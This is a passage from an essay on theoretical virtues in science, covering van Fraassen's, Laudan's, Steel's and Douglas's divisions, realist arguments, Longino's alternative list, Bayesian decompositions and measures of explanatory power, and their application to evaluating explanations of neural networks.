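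The obvious objection is that usefulness is a practical matter. McMullin excludes the benefits and costs of applying science from what he calls "theoretical science proper". If a possibly toxic drug is a patient's only hope of recovery, the decision to give it depends partly on the value of the patient's life, but whether the drug is toxic does not. False theories can also be useful, as when sailors navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns round the Earth. Some technology depends little on scientific theory. Walter Vincenti, whom Keas cites, showed that early aeronautical engineers improved wings and propellers by trial and error and with their own mathematical models.

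Agazzi's argument therefore covers only devices whose design depends on the theory. The satellite clocks meet this condition, and their behaviour is evidence for relativity because it matched a prediction, but successful predictions already count towards durability. The clocks also help drivers find their way home, but this benefit does not make relativity any more probable. Applicability can still lead to evidence that scientists would not otherwise have, since people use devices in far more places and conditions than any laboratory could arrange.

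According to Ivani, Longino would judge a research programme's development by whether people can use it to improve living conditions in a way that reduces inequalities of power. That is a reason to fund one line of research before another, but it has no bearing on which of two theories about the same facts is true.

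## Are the virtues signs of truth or aids to use?

The classes described so far group virtues by what they concern, how much a theory covers, or when a theory can show them. Several philosophers have instead divided the virtues by purpose, separating those that give us a reason to believe a theory from those that only give us a reason to work with it. These divisions cut across all five classes.

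### Four divisions by purpose

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen sharply distinguishes virtues that bear on belief from virtues that are only pragmatic. As an anti-realist, he thinks scientists can accept a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things. They need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things, observed or not, is true. He counts consistency, empirical adequacy and empirical strength (how many possible observations a theory rules out) as the virtues that bear on belief. He calls the rest pragmatic, including simplicity, unification and explanatory power. Tulodziecki reports that, for van Fraassen, these can justify using or exploring a theory but not believing it.

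Larry Laudan called a virtue epistemic if it bears on whether a theory is true, and cognitive if it is part of what makes good science. He held that every epistemic virtue is cognitive, but that many cognitive virtues, such as scope, are not epistemic. A law covering all gases makes a larger claim than the same law restricted to carbon dioxide, so it cannot be more probable, yet chemists would prefer it. According to Mohammadian, Laudan thought that some merely cognitive virtues are generally worth more than the epistemic ones.

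Daniel Steel (2010) counts a virtue as epistemic if it promotes the attainment of truths, either intrinsically or extrinsically. Accuracy and internal consistency have intrinsic value, because accurate predictions are themselves truths and a self-contradictory theory cannot be true. Testability has extrinsic value, because scientists who prefer testable theories find their mistakes sooner, even though a testable theory need not be more probable than an untestable one. If Kelly is right that preferring simple theories leads to the truth with the fewest changes of mind, simplicity has extrinsic value too.

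In *The Value of Cognitive Values*, Heather Douglas (2012) combines her distinction between minimum requirements and ideals with one between features of a theory by itself and features of its relation to the evidence.

| | Theory by itself | Theory in relation to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | internal consistency | agreement with the evidence |
| Ideal | pragmatic merits, such as simplicity or broad scope | real assurance, such as one simple theory that accounts for varied evidence |

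On this scheme, a virtue can begin as an aid to use and become a sign of truth. When chemists first propose a law for all gases, its broad scope only gives them many gases to test it on. Once the law has held in tests on thirty gases, its scope is a reason to believe it.

The next table applies the four divisions to virtues from each class.

| Virtue | Class | Van Fraassen | Laudan | Steel | Douglas |
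|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | evidential | epistemic | epistemic | intrinsic | minimum |
| Explanatory depth | evidential | pragmatic | cognitive only | extrinsic at most | depends on the evidence |
| Internal consistency | coherential | epistemic | epistemic | intrinsic | minimum |
| Simplicity | aesthetic | pragmatic | cognitive only | extrinsic in some settings | depends on the evidence |
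| Scope | coverage | pragmatic | cognitive only | extrinsic at most | depends on the evidence |
| Successful new predictions | diachronic | epistemic | epistemic | intrinsic | assurance |

Van Fraassen's distinction separates accuracy from depth within the evidential class, and successful predictions from practical usefulness within the diachronic class. Only the aesthetic class falls wholly on one side. Zukerman applied the distinction to whole classes, which hides these differences.

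### Realist arguments

Realists hold that our best theories are at least roughly true, even about things we cannot observe. Their best-known argument is that the success of these theories would be a miracle if they were false. In 1981 Laudan replied with a list of successful theories that turned out to be false, and suggested that today's theories will too.

McMullin and Stathis Psillos answered by raising the standard for success. McMullin, who held that the epistemic virtues promote "the truth-like character of science", would trust only mature theories that have long explained things and led to fruitful extensions. Psillos also requires successful new predictions and no ad hoc additions. As Mohammadian points out, these requirements are themselves virtues, so the realist's claim becomes that very virtuous theories are roughly true.

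A higher standard helps only if false theories seldom meet it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed theories are true, and that all 10 succeed, along with 5 per cent of the false ones. Then about 50 false theories succeed, and only about one in six successful theories is true. The argument from miracles leaves out how rare true theories may be, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Samuel Schindler's 2018 book makes two arguments from how scientists use the virtues. The first concerns cases where scientists accepted a theory despite evidence against it. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA is a helix although some of Rosalind Franklin's results seemed to show that it was not. They had little independent reason to distrust those results, so Schindler infers that they relied on the virtues of their model. If they had only wanted to investigate the model further, they could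 have suspended judgement about the results. The second argument is that science is our best example of rational inquiry, so we should try to interpret most scientists' choices as rational.

Nyrup, reviewing the book in *Theoretical Virtues in Science*, considers this a serious case that sceptics have to answer, but objects that Schindler may be selecting only the scientists who support him. Franklin, for example, took her evidence against the helix seriously. We now know that Watson and Crick were right, but Schindler's method requires us to judge the choice as it looked at the time. A fair test would also include scientists whose taste misled them, such as Galileo, who favoured circular orbits.

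Schindler's other argument is an attempt to overcome the base-rate problem. Kuhn had observed that scientists interpret and weigh the virtues differently. Schindler argues that if they nevertheless agree that a theory is true, their agreement would be an unlikely coincidence unless it were true. If their judgements are independent, the odds that the theory is true change like this:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (a / b)ⁿ

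Here n is the number of scientists who judge the theory true, a is the probability that a scientist would judge it true if it is true, and b is the probability that a scientist would do so if it is false. In an invented example, a is 0.6, b is 0.3, and the theory's prior probability is 0.01.

| Scientists who judge the theory true | Probability if their judgements are independent | Probability if they all repeat one judgement |
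|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

Nyrup mainly objects that Schindler has not shown the judgements to be independent. The scientists weigh the virtues differently, but they draw on much the same list. Nyrup compares them to thousands of people predicting the weather with slightly different barometers. If air pressure is only a moderately good guide to the weather, adding more barometers will never make the forecast nearly certain. The true figure for twenty scientists is probably between the two columns, but nobody knows where.

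The calculation also has to include dissenters. If twelve of twenty independent scientists judge the theory true and eight do not, its probability rises only to 0.32.

### Virtues as stand-ins for background facts

Van Fraassen points out that scientists often refuse to enlarge a theory when the enlargement would have no new observable consequences, even if it would explain more. Newton's physics would not be a better guide to anything we can observe if we added that the centre of the universe is at rest. Van Fraassen calls such additions "philosophical playthings". (He has a separate argument, about how we should revise our beliefs, against giving explanations extra credit.)

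This is a good reason not to value explanation when it makes no observable difference. But most rival scientific theories differ in predictions that nobody has tested yet, so even an anti-realist needs some way to go beyond the data. For example, the belief that a curve fitted to the planets' past positions will also fit next year's concerns empirical adequacy. Forster and Sober's statistical defence of simplicity is about this kind of prediction. If their defence works, simplicity can help an anti-realist find empirically adequate theories without indicating anything about unobservable things.

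John Norton denies that any virtue supports theories in general. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* he argues that implying a true observation isn't enough for a theory to gain support. Take the claim "Venus goes round the Sun and all bread nourishes". Seeing a full Venus supports the first half but gives us no reason to believe that all bread nourishes. Evidence for one half can support the other only if something connects them. Norton thinks that scientists cite simplicity or explanatory power as shorthand for such a connection, and that the support comes from the facts about the subject that make up the connection.

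To predict a harbour's tides, someone fitting a curve to its past records should use waves that repeat about every 12.4 hours and every 12 hours, because the Moon and the Sun raise tides at those intervals. The curve looks simple to anyone who knows this. A straight line is simpler, but it would not predict the tides.

On this view, it is a mistake to ask for a general proof that simplicity leads to truth, because an appeal to simplicity is only as strong as the facts that support it. Norton therefore also objects to treating the virtues as ends. We value freedom for its own sake, but a scientist seeking the truth should want simplicity only as a means to it. He complains that Kuhn never explained how his five criteria lead towards the truth, although this is easy to explain for consistency.

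Norton's account fits the examples of lamps, planets and plant distributions well. It helps less in fundamental physics, where scientists have few background facts to draw on. Many background facts also came from earlier inferences in which scientists may have relied on simplicity, so we would still have to ask whether simplicity was a sign of truth in those inferences.

Norton's account gives a reason to treat virtues differently from one another. Coren (2019) reports in *Evaluating epistemic virtues* that William Lycan argues every objection to conservatism, the policy of favouring beliefs we already hold, is equally an objection to the other virtues. If Norton is right, this need not be so, because facts about tides can support a preference for one kind of curve, while the mere fact that we hold a belief is no evidence about tides.

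### Virtues in metaphysics

Background facts are especially scarce in metaphysics, the part of philosophy that asks in the most general terms what exists and what it is like. David Lewis believed that there are countless other worlds as real as ours. He held that "Lewis could have been a dentist" is true because someone very similar to him is a dentist in one of them. He admitted that his theory posits a great many things, but thought the gains in unity and economy outweighed this and gave us good reason to believe it.

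In *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, Bueno and Shalkowski (2019) object that weighing a theory's advantages against its disadvantages is a way to decide what to do, not what to believe. They also argue that virtuous theories are often false. Newton's mechanics was simple, unified and explanatory, and relativity replaced it. Gottlob Frege's theory of arithmetic, which derived the truths about numbers from logic and definitions, had the same merits and turned out to contradict itself. Quantum mechanics succeeded although it was neither simple nor consistent with relativity.

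Few realists think that a theory's virtues guarantee its truth, and these cases show only that they don't. Virtues can still be evidence of truth, just as a smoke alarm going off is evidence of fire even though burnt toast sometimes triggers it. Newton's theory is also very nearly right for most purposes, and Frege's was inconsistent, so it lacked a virtue that most lists include.

Bueno and Shalkowski also accuse Lewis of circular reasoning. Unless his other worlds exist, they cannot explain why he could have been a dentist, so he cannot use the explanation to show that they exist. They say the same about Newton's mechanics, which could have explained Mercury's orbit only if Vulcan had existed. This goes too far as an objection to science. To infer that a power failure turned off the lamp and the computer, we need only ask how probable the evidence would be if the power had failed, without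 assuming that it did.

But that reply works only for hypotheses that make some observation more or less probable. We would observe exactly the same things whether or not Lewis's worlds existed, so only the virtues themselves can favour his view. Bueno and Shalkowski add that a method's success in science covers only a narrow range of questions, which is a weak basis for trusting it in metaphysics.

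### Longino's alternative list

Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, challenges the assumption that the standard lists are neutral. She compares Kuhn's criteria with six that she finds in the work of feminist scientists and critics of science:

- empirical adequacy, which is Kuhn's accuracy
- novelty: departing from accepted theories
- ontological heterogeneity: giving equal standing to different kinds of thing instead of treating them as variants of one standard kind
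- mutuality of interaction: describing factors that influence each other instead of one that controls the rest
- applicability to human needs
- diffusion of power: favouring research that people can use and join without rare expertise or expensive equipment

Some of the virtues Longino discusses oppose the standard ones. Economists have often modelled a household as if all its members shared the interests of its head. This model is simple because it contains only one kind of economic actor. A model in which husbands, wives and children have separate interests is more heterogeneous, and it shows women's activity that the simple one leaves out. When both models fit the data equally well, we can reject the second for its complexity only if simplicity is a sign of truth. Longino argues that treating it as one requires some reason to think the world is simple. Without such a reason, the preference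 for simplicity has a political effect, and we have no grounds for calling it purely cognitive. She also argues that agreement with accepted theories is a good guide only to the extent that those theories are true.

Longino claims that we cannot call one list cognitive and dismiss the other as political, but she does not say that feminists ought to adopt hers. Her argument is convincing for simplicity, since whether to expect one cause or several depends on the subject, and Norton would presumably agree. The argument does not affect accuracy, which is on both lists, or internal consistency, which she describes as fairly universally accepted. She also says that applicability and diffusion of power are pragmatic and concern the effects of adopting a theory.

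New evidence can sometimes decide between theories without appeal to either list of virtues. In the late 1970s the British government replaced a tax allowance that mostly went to fathers with a payment to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported in 1997 that family spending then shifted towards women's and children's clothing. If all members of a household had the same interests, it should not have mattered who received the money.

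### Virtues at work in false theories

Tulodziecki questions the link between the virtues and truth by examining the dispute over cholera in the 1840s and 1850s. John Snow, a London doctor, held that people caught the disease by swallowing something in contaminated water. According to the rival miasma theory, the main cause was foul air from rotting matter.

Both theories explained many facts about cholera. Snow could explain why miners, who ate underground with dirty hands, so often fell ill. Defenders of the miasma theory could explain why cholera was worst in hot weather and in crowded, badly ventilated districts, and why quarantines failed.

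John Snow's theory of cholera and the rival miasma theory both made successful predictions. Snow predicted that South London households would suffer more cholera if their water came from a dirtier stretch of the Thames. William Farr, a government statistician who favoured the miasma theory, produced an equation for how cholera deaths fall as the ground gets higher, and the figures matched it closely. His law eventually failed, but in 1961 the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir still thought the match would impress any scientist. Yet miasmas do not exist, and Tulodziecki argues that none of the parts of the theory responsible for its successes survived in the theory that replaced it.

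Realists would need to show that virtues occur only, or mostly, in theories that are roughly true. Tulodziecki thinks they are unlikely to succeed, because any theory that experts take seriously for decades will have virtues. This is a good argument against using virtues to choose between theories that experts already take seriously. It is weaker against the claim that virtues make a theory more probable than the many hypotheses that experts never took seriously. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who is the best player on a professional basketball team, where nearly everyone is tall, but tall people are still much more likely to be on the team.

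Tulodziecki's alternative, the Epistemic Labour View, is that science has many epistemic goals besides truth, such as understanding, reliability and the solution of particular problems. A virtue is epistemic when it helps scientists reach a goal they are pursuing, and idle otherwise. Suppose somebody claims that fairies cause the tides, the weather and the ocean currents. The claim has broad scope, but that scope does not help anyone predict the tides on a complicated coastline. Virtues that help scientists reach their goals therefore help to separate serious theories from pseudoscience, even if they cannot show which serious theory is true.

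This explains why people reasonably valued the virtues of the miasma theory. But Tulodziecki's list of possible goals includes explanation and unification, which are already virtues. If unification is itself a goal of science, a unifying theory promotes that goal automatically, and van Fraassen could say that the virtue has only been relabelled as a goal. The view is more informative when the goal is separate from the virtues, such as reliability, because we can then check whether unified theories are more reliable.

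### Virtues as the aim of theorizing

Mohammadian holds that the epistemic aim of scientific theorizing is to produce theories with as many virtues as possible, each to the highest possible degree. He limits this claim to theorizing by people and excludes opaque models built by machine learning. Carl Hempel had suggested something similar, and in 1983 Kuhn called Hempel's version an improvement on his own. Norton objects to this view because it treats the virtues as ends.

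Mohammadian argues that even realists should agree. He considers a cautious realist who believes in a property of an unobservable thing only when scientists have detected it. His example is the scanning electron microscope, which produces images by sweeping a narrow beam of electrons across a specimen. To build one, people needed a theory of electrons that was consistent, accurate at the nanometre scale, and broad enough to cover the beam, the lenses and the specimen. The theory also had to predict what signals the specimen would give off, agree with the theories behind the other components, and be fruitful enough for people to extend it when difficulties arose. Mohammadian concludes that anyone who wants true theories must also want virtuous ones.

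Mohammadian's microscope example does not cover the most disputed virtues. Simplicity, unification and the absence of ad hoc hypotheses are on his list of virtues, but he does not mention them among the things the microscope required. Also, we can need something to reach an aim without it being part of the aim, as when we need a boat to get to an island.

Mohammadian's argument that science cannot aim at truth alone is stronger. Geologists who counted, measured and classified every grain of sand on a stretch of beach would collect billions of truths and hardly advance geology. Scientists want significant truths, and Mohammadian thinks that virtues such as scope and explanatory power determine which truths are significant. The virtues could do this whether or not they are signs of truth.

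Mohammadian therefore expects most realists and anti-realists to agree on this aim. They seldom disagree about whether a particular choice between theories was rational, so he thinks they are arguing instead about whether the success of science needs to be explained by its truth. He names van Fraassen as the exception, because van Fraassen wants a theory to explain more only if that also makes it more empirically adequate.

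## Deriving the virtues from Bayes' rule

To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. If the explanatory virtues are signs that a hypothesis is true, each virtue should affect its prior or its likelihood. A virtue that affects neither may only make a hypothesis easier to use, or the calculation may be incomplete.

### Splitting up the calculation

In *From Probability to Consilience*, Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo divide the Bayesian calculation into parts and match the parts with virtues. They take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so each part adds to or subtracts from a hypothesis's total. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and higher probabilities have logarithms closer to zero.

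As an invented example, suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. The hypothesis that a single infection caused both gives each symptom a probability of 0.5 and both together a probability of 0.4. The rival hypothesis, that the patient has two unrelated ailments, gives each symptom a probability of 0.6 and, because the ailments are independent, both together a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

Descriptiveness measures how well a hypothesis predicts each fact by itself. We find it by adding the natural logarithms of the separate probabilities. For the infection that is ln 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −1.39, and for the two ailments it is ln 0.6 + ln 0.6, or −1.02. Co-explanation measures how much better a hypothesis predicts the facts together than its separate predictions would suggest:

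co-explanation = ln (probability of both facts / product of their separate probabilities)

For the infection this is ln (0.4 / 0.25), or 0.47. For the two ailments it is ln (0.36 / 0.36), or 0. Adding the two parts gives −0.92 for the infection and −1.02 for the ailments, which are the logarithms of 0.40 and 0.36. The infection therefore makes the evidence more probable, even though it predicts each symptom less well. It is the more probable hypothesis unless its prior is below 0.9 times its rival's, as it might be if the infection is rare. (Two hypotheses differ in co-explanation by exactly as much as they differ on Myrvold's measure of unification.)

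Power and unification are the average values of descriptiveness and co-explanation that we should expect if the hypothesis is true, so we can calculate them before we examine any patient. If the patient has the infection, the probability is 0.4 for both symptoms, 0.4 for neither, and 0.1 each for a fever alone and a rash alone. Co-explanation is 0.47 when the patient has both symptoms or neither, and −0.92 when the patient has only one. Unification is therefore 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or 0.19.

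| | One infection | Two ailments |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −1.39 | −1.02 |
| Co-explanation | 0.47 | 0 |
| Sum: logarithm of the likelihood | −0.92 | −1.02 |
| Power | −1.39 | −1.35 |
| Unification | 0.19 | 0 |
| Sum: precision | −1.19 | −1.35 |

A powerful hypothesis makes definite predictions about single facts, and a unifying one predicts patterns among facts. Patterns give scientists more to test, since ten symptoms allow only ten separate predictions but form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Predicting a pattern is also riskier. If the patient had a fever and no rash, the probability of that result would be only 0.1 under the infection hypothesis and 0.24 under the two-ailment hypothesis.

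Simplicity enters through the prior. Wojtowicz and DeDeo allow many measures of it, including the number of causes and the length of the explanation. If we halve the prior for each extra cause, the log prior of the two-ailment explanation falls by ln 2, or 0.69, and the odds favoring the infection rise from 1.1:1 to 2.2:1. Simplicity in this sense is separate from unification. A conspiracy theory, for example, can connect everything through many hidden causes, which makes it unified but not simple.

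### What follows from Bayes' rule and what does not

Descriptiveness is the logarithm of a product, and co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood to that product, so the two always add up to the logarithm of the likelihood. Anyone who uses Bayes' rule therefore gives them equal weight, even without knowing the terms.

Bayes' rule, however, does not require a prior that rewards power, unification or simplicity. Someone who adds such a reward is assuming that hypotheses of that kind are true more often. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that power and unification can each be a virtue or a vice. The physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended the least precise hypothesis that fits what we know, because it assumes the least. The choice can change which diagnosis is favored for the patient. If the two hypotheses start with equal priors and we multiply each prior by e raised to the power of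 the hypothesis's precision, the infection is favored by 1.29 to 1. If we divide instead, the two ailments are favored by 1.05 to 1.

The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation also depends on how we describe the facts. Suppose the doctor records whether the patient has a fever and whether the two symptoms agree, meaning that both are present or both absent. The infection gives a fever a probability of 0.5, agreement 0.8, and the two together 0.4, which is 0.5 × 0.8, so its co-explanation is now 0. The two ailments give a fever 0.6, agreement 0.52, and the two together 0.36, so their co-explanation is now 0.14. The totals are the same as before, but the infection no longer has the higher co-explanation. A scientist who gave extra credit for connecting facts would therefore be rewarding the way the facts were described as well as a feature of the hypothesis.

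Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that some bad reasoning comes from weighting the parts unequally. If we counted co-explanation twice, the infection's lead on the evidence would rise from 1.1:1 to 1.8:1. Conspiracy theories often explain and connect odd facts that the official account leaves to chance, so people who undervalue simplicity or other grounds for a low prior may find them convincing. This diagnosis is plausible, but some conspiracies turn out to be real, so we can't dismiss a theory just because it connects many facts.

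The next table matches the parts of the calculation with the five classes of virtue.

| Class | Virtues with a counterpart | Virtues without one |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | accuracy (likelihood); refutability, in part (precision) | explanatory depth; causal adequacy, except as a preference in the prior |
| Coherential | internal consistency (a condition for having probabilities at all); fit with other beliefs, analogy and lack of ad hoc hypotheses (prior) | none |
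| Aesthetic | simplicity (prior) | beauty, unless someone adds it to the prior |
| Coverage | unification and consilience (co-explanation); completeness (descriptiveness, if rivals leave some facts to chance) | importance |
| Diachronic | durability and successful new predictions (likelihood of later evidence) | applicability; capacity to suggest new ideas |

A virtue's match with the prior is weaker than a match with the likelihood, because we can put any preference into a prior, whether or not it is a sign of truth. Importance has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, which weighs facts by their probability and not by how much anybody cares about them. Depth is a more serious omission, because we cannot tell from these probabilities whether the flagpole explains its shadow or the shadow explains the flagpole. To answer what-if questions, we need to know what would happen if we changed something,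 besides knowing these probabilities.

### Measuring explanatory power

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, look for a single number that measures how well a hypothesis explains a fact. They begin with the idea that a powerful explanation makes the fact much less surprising, and they treat a less surprising fact as a more probable one. For a hypothesis h and a fact e, their measure is:

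(probability of h given e − probability of h given not-e) / (probability of h given e + probability of h given not-e)

The result is 1 if h guarantees e, 0 if h makes no difference to e, and −1 if h rules e out.

Schupbach and Sprenger derive this formula by listing seven conditions that a measure should meet and proving that no other formula meets them all. Four determine how the measure ranks explanations. It must depend only on probabilities, rise as h becomes more relevant to e, and stay the same when we add an irrelevant claim to h. And if e is certain to be true whenever h is false, the measure must not depend on the prior of h. The other three fix the scale. The formula must be a ratio of the simplest possible kind, it must give 0 when h and e are independent, and the score h gets for explaining the absence of e must be the negative of its score for explaining e.

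With the invented probabilities for an astronomer in 1609, the systems of Tycho and Copernicus both score 1 for explaining a full Venus, and Ptolemy's scores −0.96. The measure therefore does not help us choose between Tycho and Copernicus. Adding an irrelevant claim to either system also leaves its score unchanged. "Copernicus was right and all bread nourishes" explains a full Venus as powerfully as "Copernicus was right" does. The addition counts against the hypothesis only by lowering its prior probability.

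Measures of explanatory power differ in how they treat irrelevant additions to the fact being explained. I. J. Good's measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of e given h to the probability of e. Schupbach and Sprenger point out that, by this measure, Einstein's atomic theory explains the jittery motion of particles in a liquid exactly as well as it explains that motion together with the mating season of the American green tree frog. Their measure falls when we add the fact about the frogs. If that fact has a probability of 0.5, adding it to the full Venus lowers Copernicus's score from 1 to 0.49 on their measure and leaves it at 0.67 on Good's.

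Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori proposed a rival measure that differs from Schupbach and Sprenger's when a hypothesis explains a fact badly. On Crupi and Tentori's measure, Ptolemy's score of −0.96 does not change when we add the frogs, but on Schupbach and Sprenger's it improves slightly, to −0.94. It seems odd that adding a fact about frogs should make a bad explanation of Venus less bad. Schupbach and Sprenger have since argued against Crupi and Tentori's requirement, partly with experimental results.

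Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, object to all such measures. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. We can explain the break by saying the ball hit the window at 65 mph, or by saying you threw the ball and it hit the window at 65 mph. Once we know the ball hit the window at that speed, the throw makes the break no more probable. These measures therefore never give the longer explanation a higher score, even though it tells us more about why the window broke.

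Roche and Sober's other main example involves two causes that weaken each other's effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's risk of lung cancer is 1 per cent with neither smoking nor asbestos, 10 per cent with either alone, and 5 per cent with both. Jones smoked, inhaled asbestos and got cancer. If one person in ten inhales asbestos, the probability of cancer is 9.5 per cent given that Jones smoked, but only 5 per cent given that Jones smoked and inhaled asbestos. The account that leaves out the asbestos therefore scores higher on every measure of this type, although the fuller account describes the causes better.

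These examples seem to rule out using the measure for every kind of explanatory power. But Schupbach and Sprenger claim only to capture one familiar sense of the term, and they apply the measure only to hypotheses already known to be explanations. *Causal Explanatory Power* argues that their approach also fails to capture how a cause's explanatory power varies with background knowledge, and revises the approach for causes only.

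### A bonus for good explanations

One could instead keep Bayes' rule but, after calculating the posteriors, raise the probability of the best explanation a little further. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen argued that anybody who does this will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a patient's blood test will be positive, and a 0.6 probability that the patient has an infection if it is. The doctor plans to raise the 0.6 to 0.7 after a positive result, because an infection would be the best explanation. A bookmaker who knows this offers three bets:

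1. Before the test, the doctor sells for £60 a ticket that pays £100 if the patient has the infection. If the test is negative, they cancel the sale.
2. Also before the test, the doctor buys for £5 a ticket that pays £10 if the test is positive.
3. After a positive test, the doctor buys for £70 a ticket that pays £100 if the patient has the infection.

Each price is fair by the doctor's own probabilities at the time.

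| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Infection ticket sold before the test | +£60 | cancelled |
| Ticket on the test result | +£5 | −£5 |
| Infection ticket bought after the test | −£70 | no sale |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

If the patient has the infection, the £100 the doctor pays on the ticket sold equals the £100 received on the ticket bought. The doctor therefore loses £5 whether or not the patient has the infection. Van Fraassen uses this imagined bookmaker to show that the doctor evaluates the same bet in two incompatible ways.

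Samir Okasha, Peter Lipton and Jonathan Weisberg reply that nobody needs to add the bonus after the calculation. According to Cabrera, Lipton thought simplicity and unification could help us choose the priors, and Weisberg would use such virtues to limit which priors are correct. If the doctor already thinks that infections tend to give good explanations, the 0.6 should reflect that belief. The doctor then has no reason to change the price after the test, and the sure loss disappears. On this view, people who reason by comparing explanations are estimating the quantities in Bayes' rule without calculating them.

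This reply removes the conflict, but it does not show that lovely explanations deserve high priors. Cabrera thinks we should settle that question separately for each virtue. Fit with background knowledge clearly raises the prior. So does needing only some of a rival's auxiliary assumptions, though theories can seldom be compared this way. The case is harder to make for precision, scope and mechanism, because a theory with these virtues claims more.

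Van Fraassen argued more generally that virtues that make a theory more informative cannot support it, because they make it less probable. Mckay, in *Explanatory virtues and reasons for belief*, replies that by the same reasoning no theory would gain support from fitting the data. He also argues, rightly it seems, that the objection treats a theory and a part of the same theory as competing explanations. Newton's theory of gravity is less probable than the part of it that concerns falling stones, but nobody has to choose between them. We do have to choose between Newton's theory and an incompatible one, and there the more informative theory can easily be the more probable.

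Wesley Salmon suggested grounding priors in fact by estimating how often hypotheses of a given kind have succeeded. He believed that simple and unifying hypotheses succeed more often. To check this, we would have to count the failures as well, and Cabrera knew of no detailed study that had done so.

In *The Art of Abduction*, Igor Douven defends giving a bonus to the best explanation. He argues that departing from Bayes' rule can be rational and that versions of inference to the best explanation can perform better than Bayesian methods. His simulations use a coin whose bias towards heads is one of eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. According to a review of the book, Douven first applies Bayes' rule, then adds a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the tosses and lowers the others so that the probabilities add up to 1.

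If the eleven biases start out equally probable and seven of ten tosses land heads, Bayes' rule gives a bias of 0.7 a probability of 0.29. A bonus of 0.1 raises it to 0.39 and leaves 0.61 for the other ten. If each bias really is equally common among the coins, no rule can beat Bayes' rule on average by the usual measures of accuracy. Any advantage of the bonus must therefore lie elsewhere, for example in reaching a confident belief sooner, which may help someone who needs an answer quickly. The example also shows little about explanation, because the bias that best "explains" the tosses is the one closest to the observed share of heads, and a bonus for closeness would have the same effect.

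Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, answers Douven's criticisms with arguments about practical gains and accuracy, and concludes that Bayes' rule is the only rational way to respond to evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exact form of inference to the best explanation and its status as a norm are both still controversial.

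### Judging explanations of neural networks

Researchers have also used these formulas in work on neural networks, which are computer models that learn from data by adjusting many internal values called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Two groups studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, though both seemed valid for the same model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call for explicit criteria for choosing in such cases.

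They take accuracy, precision, descriptiveness, co-explanation, power and unification from the Bayesian scheme, and add consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from Kuhn. They define fruitfulness as the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when it was proposed. For simplicity, they allow either a count of entities or a measure of length. They also include the use of general laws, from Carl Hempel's account of explanation, and the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary.

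Deutsch illustrates this with the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone visits Hades. The myth is refutable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, whereas Australia has its winter during the Greek summer. But we could replace any of the gods without changing the predictions. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. We can change hardly any detail of this explanation without spoiling its predictions.

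Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation like this:

score = log (accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability the explanation gives to the known data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. The rigged version of Galileo's law fits the same three measurements as the original but needs more symbols. Deleting the extra product raises its score, so the rigged version is easy to vary.

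If we measure complexity in bits and halve a hypothesis's prior for every bit, the score equals the logarithm of the posterior, apart from a constant. In this form, Deutsch's criterion consists only of likelihood and a preference for simplicity, and it compares an explanation with its near neighbours instead of with all its rivals. The formula also misses part of his idea. Swapping Demeter for a goddess with an equally long name leaves the score unchanged, so the myth could still score at least as high as all its near neighbours. If we required every edit to lower the score, the modern explanation would count as easy to vary too, because renaming the Earth would not lower its score.

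Their measure of ad hocness has a similar gap. It is the probability of an added hypothesis minus its probability given the original explanation and background theories, so it is positive only if these count against the addition. Nothing in Ptolemy's theory counted for or against his rule that the centre of Venus's epicycle stays in line with the Sun, so the rule would score zero. But Schindler, whose account they adapt, requires only that the theory give no good reason for an addition for it to be ad hoc.

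Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their virtues to four methods for explaining neural networks. In clustering, researchers sort a network's inputs or internal signals into groups and describe its behaviour using a typical member of each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In circuit analysis, researchers look for the part of a network that carries out a particular task. With compact proofs, they turn an explanation of a network into a proof that its accuracy is at least a certain figure.

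| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | testable; users can choose how simple it is | not causal; usually inaccurate for complex models |
| Sparse autoencoders | accurate, fairly simple and testable on new data | easy to vary |
| Circuits | causal; researchers can test them by intervening in the network | little unification; no general laws |
| Compact proofs | reward accuracy, precision and simplicity together | nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models |

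Sparse autoencoders are easy to vary because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary, and some features hardly affect what the network does. Ayonrinde and others reduced the problem by counting the bits needed to describe the signals instead of the number of active features, which gave them a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. Researchers who look for circuits want them to behave like the whole network, leave out nothing relevant and include nothing unnecessary, but they often cannot have all three.

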